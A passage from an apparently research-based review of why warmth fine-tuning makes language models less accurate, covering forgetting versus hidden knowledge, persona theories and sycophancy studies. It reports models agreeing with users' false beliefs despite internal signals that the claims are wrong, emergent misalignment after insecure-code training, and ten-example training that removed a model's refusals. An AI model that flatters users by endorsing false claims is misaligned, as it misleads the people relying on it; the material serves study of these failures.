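Dang and colleagues also found that after training on unknown people, the model gave less attention to the person's name in the question, and they propose this as a cause of the errors. (Attention is how a language model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one.) Less attention to the name leaves more for the surrounding words, which would explain why errors follow the wording. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when they penalized changes in attention during training, accuracy on real facts from Wikidata improved even though attention to the names fell further.

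They also found that a small number of unknown facts did much more harm when they were the only facts of their type in the fine-tuning data. When every example about universities concerned unknown people, accuracy dropped steeply, even if there were few such examples. Including some known people made the drop considerably smaller.

### What this means for tone

Careful rewrites, like those of Ibrahim and colleagues, change a response's tone but keep its facts. If a model has already stored those facts, the account based on stored facts predicts very little damage.

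In the three-country example, suppose the training data says in a very warm tone that Athens is in Greece, and the model already gives Greece a probability of 0.99 and the other two countries 0.005 each. The errors are 0.005, −0.01 and 0.005. Multiplying them by the errors for Milan and adding the results gives −0.00075, compared with −0.09 for Bergadena. The conflict is 120 times smaller because the model has almost nothing left to learn about Athens.

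The friendly words have large errors because the model would seldom have written them. But those errors are on tokens like "Oh" and "lovely", while the errors for Milan are on the names of countries. In this simplified memory, a step that makes "Oh" more probable at the start of a reply has almost no effect on whether the model ranks Italy above Greece for Milan. Real networks are more complicated because tone training can also change the layers that compute the keys, which Kaplan and colleagues' derivation holds fixed. Gradient interference in those layers could damage stored facts.

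A model also needs little information to learn a tone. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in ten tones, including sarcastic, melancholic and sycophantic. Another model correctly identified the tone of 96.3% of the responses. When they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on Wikipedia articles about recent events, it correctly answered only 11% of questions about them. They estimate that a writing style contains about 5 bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of facts.

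This comparison exaggerates the difference between learning tone and learning facts. The tone data and the tone test were both conversations, whereas the factual data were articles and the factual test was an exam. In about 4,000 further experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that format and quantity explained much of the gap, and that a model learns facts about the world roughly as easily as facts about a persona it should adopt. They also didn't test whether learning a tone made Gemini lose any of its older knowledge.

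Tone training can harm a model this way only if the responses contain facts that the model hasn't stored. The responses in the warmth experiments may well have contained such facts. The conversations came from ShareGPT, so the facts in them came from ChatGPT, and a model with 8 billion weights probably hasn't stored all of those. That would help explain why Shi and colleagues' small models lost accuracy after training on ChatGPT's original responses, with no change of tone.

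But unfamiliar facts are unlikely to be the main cause, because the timing doesn't fit well. In the experiments of Gekhman and Kaplan, new facts caused harm only after the model had learned them, which took several passes through the data. In the Alpaca experiment, accuracy on known facts stayed at or above its starting point for the first three passes. Shi and colleagues made a single pass, with LoRA and a lower learning rate, and still saw losses of up to 14 points on TriviaQA. Unfamiliar facts could still have contributed, especially since Dang and colleagues found clear harm after only three passes when whole types of fact were new.

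Unfamiliar facts are an even less likely cause of the errors in Qwen-32B and Llama-70B. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of these two models on much the same facts, and they did little worse than the originals and sometimes better. If unfamiliar facts had caused the warm models' errors, the cold models should have made them too. We can't tell from this comparison whether unfamiliar facts caused the errors in the other models.

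The warm models' results all come from copies saved after the second of ten training passes, so a longer run might give different results. If accuracy kept falling in later copies while warmth stayed the same, unfamiliar facts would be a plausible cause, and the fall should be steepest in the smallest model.

Training on familiar facts can also do some damage. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones dropped from about 16% to between 4% and 5%, lower than after training that included Unknown facts. They suggest that training on easy questions makes a model worse at recalling facts that are harder to retrieve. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts also fell, from about 64% to 60%, while accuracy on HighlyKnown ones rose by a couple of points. Weighted by how common each grade was in their questions, the net loss is about one point of accuracy. That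 is small compared with the 4.9 points that warm models lost on TriviaQA, but a developer couldn't avoid it by filtering unfamiliar facts out of the training data.

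## Are the facts erased or only unused?

When fine-tuning makes a model miss a question it used to get right, the training may have erased the fact from its weights, or the fact may still be there without affecting the answer. Most experiments that can distinguish these cases have found the fact still there, at least early in training. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on a warmth-tuned model, but the pattern of errors in warm models suggests they still store many of the facts they get wrong.

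An erased fact is harder to restore than an unused one. A developer can recover an unused fact with some training on other facts, and sometimes with only a prompt. To restore an erased fact, the developer has to find out that it is missing and teach it to the model again.

### Recovering lost answers

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They pretrained a model on text about 100,000 of them, taught it to answer questions about the same people, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

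To test whether the model had lost the facts, researchers took copies of it from different points in training. They retrained each copy for one pass on questions about half of the people it had originally learned about, then tested it on the other half. The retraining didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored almost 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. Without the retraining, the model scored about 20% on the ordinary test at the end of training.

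Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". They think the model keeps most of its knowledge but loses the ability to apply it to the task. Their recovery used half of the old questions, whereas another experiment needed only ten examples. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent cut its refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. But refusing is a single habit, so this result is weaker evidence about thousands of separate facts.

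A prompt can sometimes recover a fact. Developers can edit a model's weights to change one stored fact, such as an outdated one. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes trained, reusable prompts that steer edited models back toward their original answers without changing the weights. On unedited facts, the prompts raised average recall across three models by 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting. So even before any fine-tuning, a model may store facts that it fails to give when asked normally.

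### How training can hide a fact

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how so many facts can disappear at once and then come back. They extend the associative memory described earlier, in which each subject has a key. Here every key has a part that all subjects share and a part of its own:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The shared part, *μ*, might come from the wording of the question, while *e*ᵢ is specific to one subject. The subject-specific parts barely overlap, so any two keys overlap by about α. If the new facts all push the model toward similar answers, each training step moves the model's internal state for every old fact in the same direction, by an amount proportional to α.

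Suppose that all the new facts have answers in South America. These invented scores show what could happen to the model's answer about Milan:

| | Italy | Spain | Peru | Chile | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Italy |
| After a shared shift toward South America | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Peru |
| After damage to this fact alone | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Spain |

In the second row, the fact is only hidden. Italy still scores higher than Spain, and subtracting 5 points from every South American country would restore the right answer for Milan and every other European city. No general correction like this would repair the third row.

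Palit and colleagues saw both kinds of damage in a small transformer, the type of network used in all the language models discussed here. They pretrained it on two groups of invented people whose answers came from separate lists, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly and permanently declined. The model never saw the first group again, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

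The recovery depends on a normalization layer, which rescales each internal state to a fixed size, so a large shared shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one subject from another. Once the model has learned to tell the new people apart, further training reverses the shift because it weakens those distinctions.

The collapse occurs only when the new answers differ from the old ones as a group. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from both lists, recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily. That case resembles the experiments in which Kaplan and colleagues assigned invented places to real countries, so the losses in those experiments may have been mostly lasting damage to individual facts.

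Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, on new facts. When the new facts were randomly assigned to invented people, recall of old facts collapsed, recovered and then eroded. When they matched real products to their manufacturers, recall never recovered. They suggest that a product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared shift stayed useful and training did not push the model to undo it. They then removed the strongest single direction from the total change to each weight matrix, which brought back most of the old facts in both cases. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect.

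This is good evidence that much of the lost knowledge was hidden rather than erased, though it comes from one pretrained model. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but it did more than undo the training, because at the same accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had.

Warm responses have a lot in common, which should favour a large shared shift. Warmth also stays useful in every example, so by this account training would never undo the shift, and any facts it hid would stay hidden. This prediction is extrapolated from training on facts. A shift toward friendly words would hide a country's name only if those words competed with it where the answer should appear.

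### How long unused knowledge survives

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long a model keeps something it has stopped using. They used an artificial grammar so that they knew every rule the model could have learned. The grammar starts with one symbol and splits every symbol into two in each of four rounds, which gives a sequence of 16. Each symbol can split into any of six interchangeable pairs, like six ways to phrase the same idea. The model sees only the finished sequences.

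After pretraining a small transformer on the full grammar, they fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. The other pairs were simply absent from the data. Luo and colleagues then took two main measurements:

- **Use:** They let the model write sequences and counted how often it used a deleted pair.
- **Representation:** They replaced a pair in a sequence with a deleted pair of the same meaning, and checked whether the model's internal state stayed the same. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the two as synonyms.

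Use of the deleted pairs soon fell from a half to almost zero. The similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before starting to fall. During that time, the model could still interpret deleted pairs when they appeared earlier in a sequence.

The two processes respond differently to the learning rate. With the Adam optimizer, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If successive steps push the same way, the weight moves a distance of about η*t* in *t* steps. If they push in random directions, most of the movement cancels out and the distance is about η√*t*. The number of steps needed to cover a distance *D* is therefore

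$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Across three learning rates, the time to suppress the deleted pairs followed the first formula and the time to lose their representations followed the second. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would make suppression take ten times as long and representational loss a hundred times as long. If the result holds outside the grammar, which Luo and colleagues did not test, a developer can use a lower learning rate to get the same change in behaviour with much less damage to the representations.

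To check the explanation, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down options that were already very improbable. The representations still decayed on the same schedule, so random drift in the weights seems to have eroded them, rather than continued suppression.

Unused knowledge can still be hard to recover, though. When Luo and colleagues retrained the model on the full grammar, it picked up most of the deleted rules much faster than a new model would. But relearning took longer the later it began, even while the representations still looked intact. When they prompted the model with the first half of a sequence containing deleted pairs, it still wrote the second half almost entirely with the kept pairs.

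They repeated the experiment with natural language, pretraining a model with 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuning it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French. To see whether it could still process French, they compared its internal states for real French sentences and for the same sentences with the words shuffled. These states became more alike only after about step 100, which suggests that the model was losing the meaning of the sentences.

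At step 100, retraining on both languages restored the model's French almost immediately. By step 1,000, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model trained only on English. The same happened with English and Turkish, which share much less structure than English and French do. Both processes appeared in real language too, but the period in which recovery took little retraining ended much sooner than in the grammar.

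Another experiment is closer to fine-tuning for tone because it changed how programs were written but not what they did. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two small coding models on programs rewritten to use one style of indentation or one way of formatting text. They report the same separation of timescales only "in limited cases".

In all these experiments, the model stopped using something that the new data left out. Warm training data leaves out the plain style and most facts. Nothing in the training maintains those facts, just as nothing maintained the deleted rules, so a long run might gradually erase them through random drift. The bilingual model began to lose its French after about 100 steps at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵. If the inverse-square rule applied there, the same loss would begin after about 3,600 steps at Ibrahim and colleagues' rate of 10⁻⁵. Their warm models trained for a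 few hundred steps. The comparison is very rough, since those models are far larger and most of them used LoRA, but it gives no reason to expect much erasure.

### What post-training leaves in place

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the internals of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with those of versions after SFT, the first stage of a developer's ordinary post-training, and after the full process.

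They located facts by a method called patching, which takes three runs. In the first, the model judges a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers record its hidden states, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. In the second, it judges a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". In the third, it judges the false statement again, but the researchers replace one hidden state with its counterpart from the first run. They then record

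$$\log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

If the swap moves the answer toward TRUE, that token and layer carry information about the fact. Repeating the swap for every token and layer maps where the model holds the fact.

For the Llama models, the maps from before and after post-training had correlations of 0.979 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which may have raised these correlations. Individual points on the maps still differed by up to half of the full scale.

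A fact can stay in the same place while its representation changes, so they also swapped hidden states between models. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Post-training seems to keep the old representations usable and add new ones that don't work in the base model.

Du and colleagues also subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones, which gives a direction that separates them. A classifier built from the base model's direction sorted the post-trained Llama models' hidden states about as well as one built from their own directions, with accuracies within four points on all six sets of statements.

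Post-training can change such directions. The Llama instruct model refused every harmless request in the test when the researchers added its own refusal direction to its hidden states, but only 8% when they added the base model's. The truth direction's stability is more convincing because a similar comparison found a large change in refusal.

The study did not explain why instruct models are overconfident. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, units in the last layer that make a model's probabilities more or less spread out without changing their order, much as temperature does. Mostly the same neurons had this role before and after post-training, with nearly the same weights. But the researchers compared the neurons' weights, not how strongly they fired on questions, so the neurons could still behave differently after post-training.

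All of the factual tests put four worked examples in the prompt and had the model label short, unambiguous statements, using only TRUE or FALSE. A model that can correctly label a true statement about Paris may still fail to produce the fact in a conversation, and the warm models lost accuracy in free-text answers.

### Agreeing despite an internal signal of error

When a model agrees with a false claim, it may have no internal representation that the claim is false, or it may have one and agree anyway. Pandey (2026) argues for the second account in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, using evidence from twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Pandey uses "know" to mean that the models' activations distinguish true claims from false ones, and makes no claim about awareness.

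Pandey studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. In one set of prompts, a user stated an answer to a trivia question and asked, "Am I correct?" In another, with different facts, the model had to say whether a statement was true or false. For each set, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between right and wrong claims. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both tasks. Across the twelve models, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same, while chance would produce about one shared head per model.

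The heads could overlap because they respond to any kind of judgment, so Pandey ran controls. When the comparison task no longer involved correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 heads to 5. Tasks about sentiment or topic also overlapped more than chance, but clearly less than the tasks about correctness. The heads therefore seem to have a broad role in evaluating statements, especially their correctness.

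Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference, not knowledge. The result doesn't generalize well. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points. Accuracy stayed at 50%, but guessing would give the same score, so this doesn't show that knowledge survived. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect, although removing the sycophancy direction from the model's activations did raise agreement.

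A different result for Qwen3-8B supports the main claim better. The model agreed with the user on every held-out sycophancy prompt, but its activations still contained information about correctness. Pandey trained a simple classifier on the model's activations for users' right and wrong claims, then tested it on neutral statements. Given one true and one false statement, the classifier would rank them correctly about 85% of the time. The figure was similar in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but only 61% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

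Pandey also looked for a point in the middle layers where the model favors the right answer before later layers reverse this. Pandey found signs of it in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but not in Llama-3.1-70B. In the largest models, agreement does not seem to come from a distinct late step.

Training can change how often a model agrees with false claims without changing the signal. Pandey used DPO to train Mistral-7B to disagree with false claims, and its sycophancy fell from 28% to 2%, but the classifier worked almost as well as before. The signal also changed little in a control model trained on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled. Warmth training might raise agreement without changing the signal, but Pandey did not test a warm model.

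Such findings also vary between models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained a classifier to detect either agreement with false facts or agreement with opinions, then tested it on the other. In Gemma-3-12B it worked nearly as well on both, but in Llama-3.1-8B its score fell by 0.22 to 0.30 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This drop is another reason to doubt that Shi and colleagues' opinion questions show how readily Llama-3.1-8B accepts a false fact.

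### What the warm models' errors suggest

The clearest sign that warmth can cause errors without erasing facts comes from models that had no warmth training. Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in the system prompts of the original Qwen-32B and Llama-70B. When users stated a false belief, errors rose by as much as 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B. A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any facts the models had stored were still there. The effect was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may have done some further damage.

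The effect of sadness also suggests that the facts are unused rather than erased. The warm Qwen-32B lost about twice as much accuracy when the same questions came with a sad sentence. An erased fact would be missing whatever the user's mood, so erasure can't easily explain the additional loss.

Warm models also kept most of their MMLU scores, which is weaker evidence that the facts were not erased. Choosing among four options is easier than recalling an answer unaided, so a partly eroded fact might be enough for MMLU but not for a free-text reply. The MMLU questions were also different from the ones the warm models had got wrong.

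Llama-8B is the exception, as its MMLU score fell 8.6 points. But its accuracy on plain free-text questions barely changed, and widespread erasure should have lowered both.

No study of the internals of a warmth-tuned model has settled whether the tuning erases facts or only leaves them unused. Cheung and Yang examined the activations of such models, but they studied compliance, not facts.

Researchers could test this in three ways that take fairly little compute. They could give the warm models the original multiple-choice options for the MedQA questions they missed in free text. They could follow Zheng and colleagues by retraining a warm model on plain answers to half of the questions it no longer answered correctly, then testing it on the other half. Or they could remove the strongest direction from each weight update, as Palit and colleagues did, which would be easy here because a LoRA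 update of rank 8 contains at most eight directions. If accuracy recovered on questions that the repair had not taught, the facts were still in the model. If it didn't, the facts might be gone, or these methods might be unable to recover them.

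## Why might warmth bring agreement with false beliefs?

A warm model may agree with a false belief even when it still stores the right answer, because people who want to seem kind often soften corrections, avoid contradicting each other and tell white lies. A model trained on human text may have learned these habits as part of a warm manner, so training it to sound warm may produce them too. This associated-traits explanation describes a kind of negative transfer, in which training for tone makes the model worse at correcting people.

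Experiments support parts of this explanation. A prompt that asks for warmth can cause similar errors without changing any weights. Most of the small models researchers have tested also agree with users more often when playing more agreeable characters. But nobody has traced the whole path from warm training examples to agreement with a false belief. A competing explanation is that models give too much weight to any claim in a conversation, whoever makes it.

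### The argument in steps

Ibrahim and colleagues proposed the associated-traits explanation as the hypothesis behind their warmth experiment. It depends on three premises:

1. In human text, warm wording and accommodating behaviour tend to occur together.
2. Language models learn this connection, so a shift toward warm wording also brings a shift toward accommodation.
3. Warmth fine-tuning causes such a shift, which is why warm models agree with false beliefs more often.

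Ibrahim and colleagues cite research on politeness and white lies to support the idea that warm wording and softened corrections occur together in human text. They did not measure how often this happens in pretraining data, and the research they cite describes how people behave with each other. The pattern is plausible, but the same data presumably includes many examples of kind teachers and doctors correcting mistakes.

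Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed 300,000 conversations for *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) and reduced the thousands of values in Claude's responses to four axes. One axis runs from emotional warmth to rigour, so responses that lean toward one tend to lean away from the other. This could reflect what people ask about, since questions about grief call for warmth and questions about code call for rigour.

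Warm training examples may also teach a model more directly to go along with users. Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to increase "validating language", along with empathy, inclusive pronouns and an informal style. GPT-4o had to preserve the facts when it rewrote the responses, but a response can keep every fact and still begin by praising the user's thinking. A model trained to approve of users might also approve of their claims, regardless of what it learned about warmth in pretraining.

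### Warmth without training

Ibrahim and colleagues' system-prompt experiment is the strongest evidence against forgetting as the full explanation. Warmth instructions alone made the original Qwen-32B and Llama-70B less accurate when users stated a false belief. No weights had changed, so the models must already have been able to respond more warmly and less accurately.

The result doesn't show that fine-tuning works the same way. A model might also treat a request for warmth as a request to side with the user. It would then be following its instructions rather than showing an association from pretraining.

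Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Four increased in warmth, from a minimal prompt that asked for direct answers without emotional language to an extreme one that strongly prioritized emotional connection. A fifth, the "global warmth" prompt, reproduced Ibrahim and colleagues' approach of asking for warmth everywhere. The other three set conditions on warmth: one reserved it for emotional content, one put accuracy first, and one warned against sycophancy.

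These are some of the scores under the minimal prompt, which served as the baseline, and under global warmth:

| Model | Test | Minimal prompt | Global warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 73.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K (mathematics) | 39.0% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-ended medical reasoning | 43.4% | 21.7% |

GPT-4o-mini lost 11 points on TriviaQA, too large a drop to be chance with 500 questions. Its mathematics score also fell steadily as the prompts became warmer, from 91.5% to 84.6%. The selective prompt, which asked for warmth only with emotional content, kept the mathematics score within about a point of the baseline and gave the best TriviaQA score of all eight prompts. GPT-4o-mini therefore still had the knowledge and could use it in a conversation that allowed for warmth.

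Some of the TriviaQA loss may again come from exact-match scoring, which can mark down a chatty response with the right name in it.

Llama's gain in mathematics is harder to reconcile with a general trade-off between warmth and accuracy. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long warmth prompt helped structure the model's reasoning. The minimal prompt may also have lowered the baseline, because a model that has to answer directly may skip the intermediate steps a mathematics problem needs.

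None of the prompts eliminated sycophancy. Even with the most effective one, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user on 89.0% of the questions and Llama on 77.2%. A model can therefore be very agreeable without being asked to be warm, although these were opinion questions, not factual ones.

### Do agreeable characters agree more?

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested the link between personality and agreement more directly. They wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and used system prompts to have 13 small instruct models play them. Each model first rated every character on 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then responded in character to 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement.

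In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). Of the other four models, the smallest agreed with everything, two had weak negative correlations, and GPT-OSS 20B had a moderate negative correlation (−0.48).

A strong correlation can go with a small difference in behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B agreed only 5% of the time on average when it played a character, and the reported spread implies a gap of roughly 8 points between the more and less agreeable halves of the characters. It agreed 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant, and more than 99% of the characters made it less sycophantic than that, including nearly all the agreeable ones.

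Most of the other models also agreed less when they played a character. Shah and colleagues suggest that a character anchors the model's behaviour. If so, training the ordinary assistant to be warmer may have a different effect from prompting the model to play a character.

The experiment is also partly circular. The questionnaire measures a preference for avoiding conflict, so a high score partly means that the character's description already implied agreement. A better test of the associated-traits explanation would describe how characters speak but not how they handle disagreement. The prompts were also about opinions. A program classified the responses by matching keywords, so a character who said "I see your point" before disagreeing might have been counted as agreeing.

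### How a shift in character could raise agreement

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes a theory called the persona selection model, which explains how training on a narrow set of examples could change behaviour those examples never show. In this theory, a language model learns to simulate many kinds of characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Further fine-tuning then favours whichever characters would be most likely to write the new examples.

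A simple way to express this is to treat the model as a mixture of characters, *c*:

$$P(\text{agree}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{agree} \mid c)$$

Suppose a model can play only two characters, an expert who agrees with false beliefs 5% of the time and a supportive friend who does so 30% of the time. If the model starts with 90% of its weight on the expert, it agrees with false beliefs 7.5% of the time. A developer then trains it on warm responses, which need not contain any false beliefs but which the friend is ten times as likely as the expert to write. By Bayes' rule, the friend's weight rises from 10% to about 53%, and the model's agreement with false beliefs rises to about 18%.

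In the most famous case of such a spread, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to the persona account, the training shifts the model toward malicious characters because someone who writes insecure code without warning the user is more likely to be malicious in other ways.

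Costa and Vicente repeated the insecure-code training on four large models. None showed a statistically detectable drop in MMLU accuracy, though the 228 questions used were too few to rule out a drop of a few points. Warmth fine-tuning also left most MMLU scores intact, so in both cases a model's behaviour changed much more than its performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

But even harmless training can affect a model's characters. Costa and Vicente had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. The original model chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time, compared with 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. They propose that harmful fine-tuning partly damages a model's ability to tell characters apart, as well as favouring the darker ones. The secure-code result suggests that researchers studying warm models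 also need a control model with neutral training before they can attribute a change in character to warmth.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers find it by taking the difference between the model's activations when it displays the trait and when it doesn't. Adding the vector to the activations makes the trait stronger. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes work in which Chen and colleagues could both monitor and alter traits with such vectors, including one for sycophancy.

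*Playing Devil's Advocate* used vectors for whole roles, such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had made for a different purpose. In two models, these vectors reduced sycophancy about as well as a method designed to target it. This suggests that a model's readiness to agree is connected to the broader character it is playing. The experiment did not test warmth, however, because skeptics are defined by doubt rather than coldness.

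Cheung and Yang found that the directions for warmth and compliance became less closely aligned after warmth training, which is a reason to be cautious about this explanation. If the training worked by strengthening a link between the two, the alignment should have increased. The explanation could still hold if warmth and compliance were already linked, and training only made the model warmer and therefore more compliant.

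### How far a trait spreads between subjects

If a warm model learns to accommodate users in conversations about their personal lives, it may do the same in conversations about medicine. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far two traits, unsafe advice and sycophancy, spread between subjects. They trained five instruct models on answers that displayed one of the traits in a single subject, then counted how often that trait appeared when the models answered questions about that subject and others.

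The two rates followed a regular relation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The slope β measures how quickly the trait increases on another subject as it increases on the one in the training data. For each pair of subjects, a single line fit all five models fairly well, despite their different sizes and designs. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the use of LoRA mostly moved a model along that line. Developers using those settings could reduce the trait's spread to other subjects only by teaching it less thoroughly.

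Changing which layers they trained did alter the slope for unsafe advice. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on medical questions and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. The table shows what those slopes would mean if both lines had the same intercept, α = −0.5, which is an invented value:

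| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe DIY answers, first layers trained | Unsafe DIY answers, last layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

A lower slope helps only after the model has learned the behaviour well, which matches Mukherjee and colleagues' findings. Training the later layers reduced the slope for all ten pairs of subjects.

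Whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained, a model's rate of sycophancy was nearly the same in its answers about law as in those about finance, security and sport. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily than unsafe advice. A developer therefore probably can't confine it to one subject by training only the last few layers.

These models were trained on sycophantic answers, so the experiment shows how sycophancy spreads from one subject to another. The associated-traits explanation also requires warmth to produce sycophancy, which the experiment didn't test because the models had no training on warmth.

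Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This would weaken the associated-traits explanation if warmth fine-tuning were equally narrow. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained on six types of request, including factual questions, so their models needed to generalize less.

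The method of training may matter too. Researchers on Anthropic's alignment team found that examples of good behaviour were often not enough to make a model behave well in unfamiliar situations. Training worked better when it taught Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or gave it richer descriptions of its character. Even fictional stories about admirable AI systems improved its behaviour on tests that were very different from the stories.

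The warm models agreed with more false beliefs even though warmth fine-tuning uses only examples, and this evidence suggests that training on examples alone often generalizes poorly. One possible reason is that instruct models are already inclined to agree, so a little training in that direction has a large effect, whereas a new virtue has to be taught from scratch.

### Agreement as ordinary updating

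Models often accept false claims without any warmth training. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a user stated a wrong answer as a belief. Across seven model families, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. Explaining the effect of warmth therefore means explaining why warm models agree even more often.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a model agrees with false beliefs because it gives unsupported claims too much weight as evidence, and that this has little to do with pleasing the user. A useful model has to revise its answers when a conversation gives it new information, such as a search result or a correction. They think factual sycophancy is a failure of this general ability.

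Researchers gave four advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic questions they could answer correctly, added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option, and varied who made the claim. Claims attributed to experts and reference works changed the models' answers far more often than claims attributed to users, though users had more influence than a neutral third party. When a user and an apparently reliable source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers usually followed the source. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

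To test whether the prospect of the user's approval influenced the models' answers, Shapira and colleagues told the models in some prompts that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The false claim had about the same influence either way. In both versions, however, they also told the models that only factual correctness would count toward the score. This may have discouraged flattery, which makes the test less decisive.

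The associated-traits explanation also doesn't require a model to seek approval. A model that has taken on an accommodating character might agree out of habit, regardless of who reads its answers. So the private-grader result is evidence against approval-seeking but not against associated traits.

The second part of the study looked for the weights involved. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Shapira and colleagues estimated how much the loss on a sycophantic response would rise if they set a given weight *w* to zero:

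$$\Delta \ell \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

A large positive score means that removing the weight would make the sycophantic response less probable. After excluding weights that mattered for neutral questions and general instructions, the researchers set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero, or about one in ten million. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, while general abilities changed little.

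The same change made the models less willing to accept information from experts, reference works and tools, even when it would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different examples produced a 70% to 85% match, so the two abilities overlap considerably but are not identical.

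Sycophancy and useful updating also varied together across finished models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a reliable source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim was correct. A model can therefore have a low rate of sycophancy partly because it rarely changes its answers, even when they are wrong.

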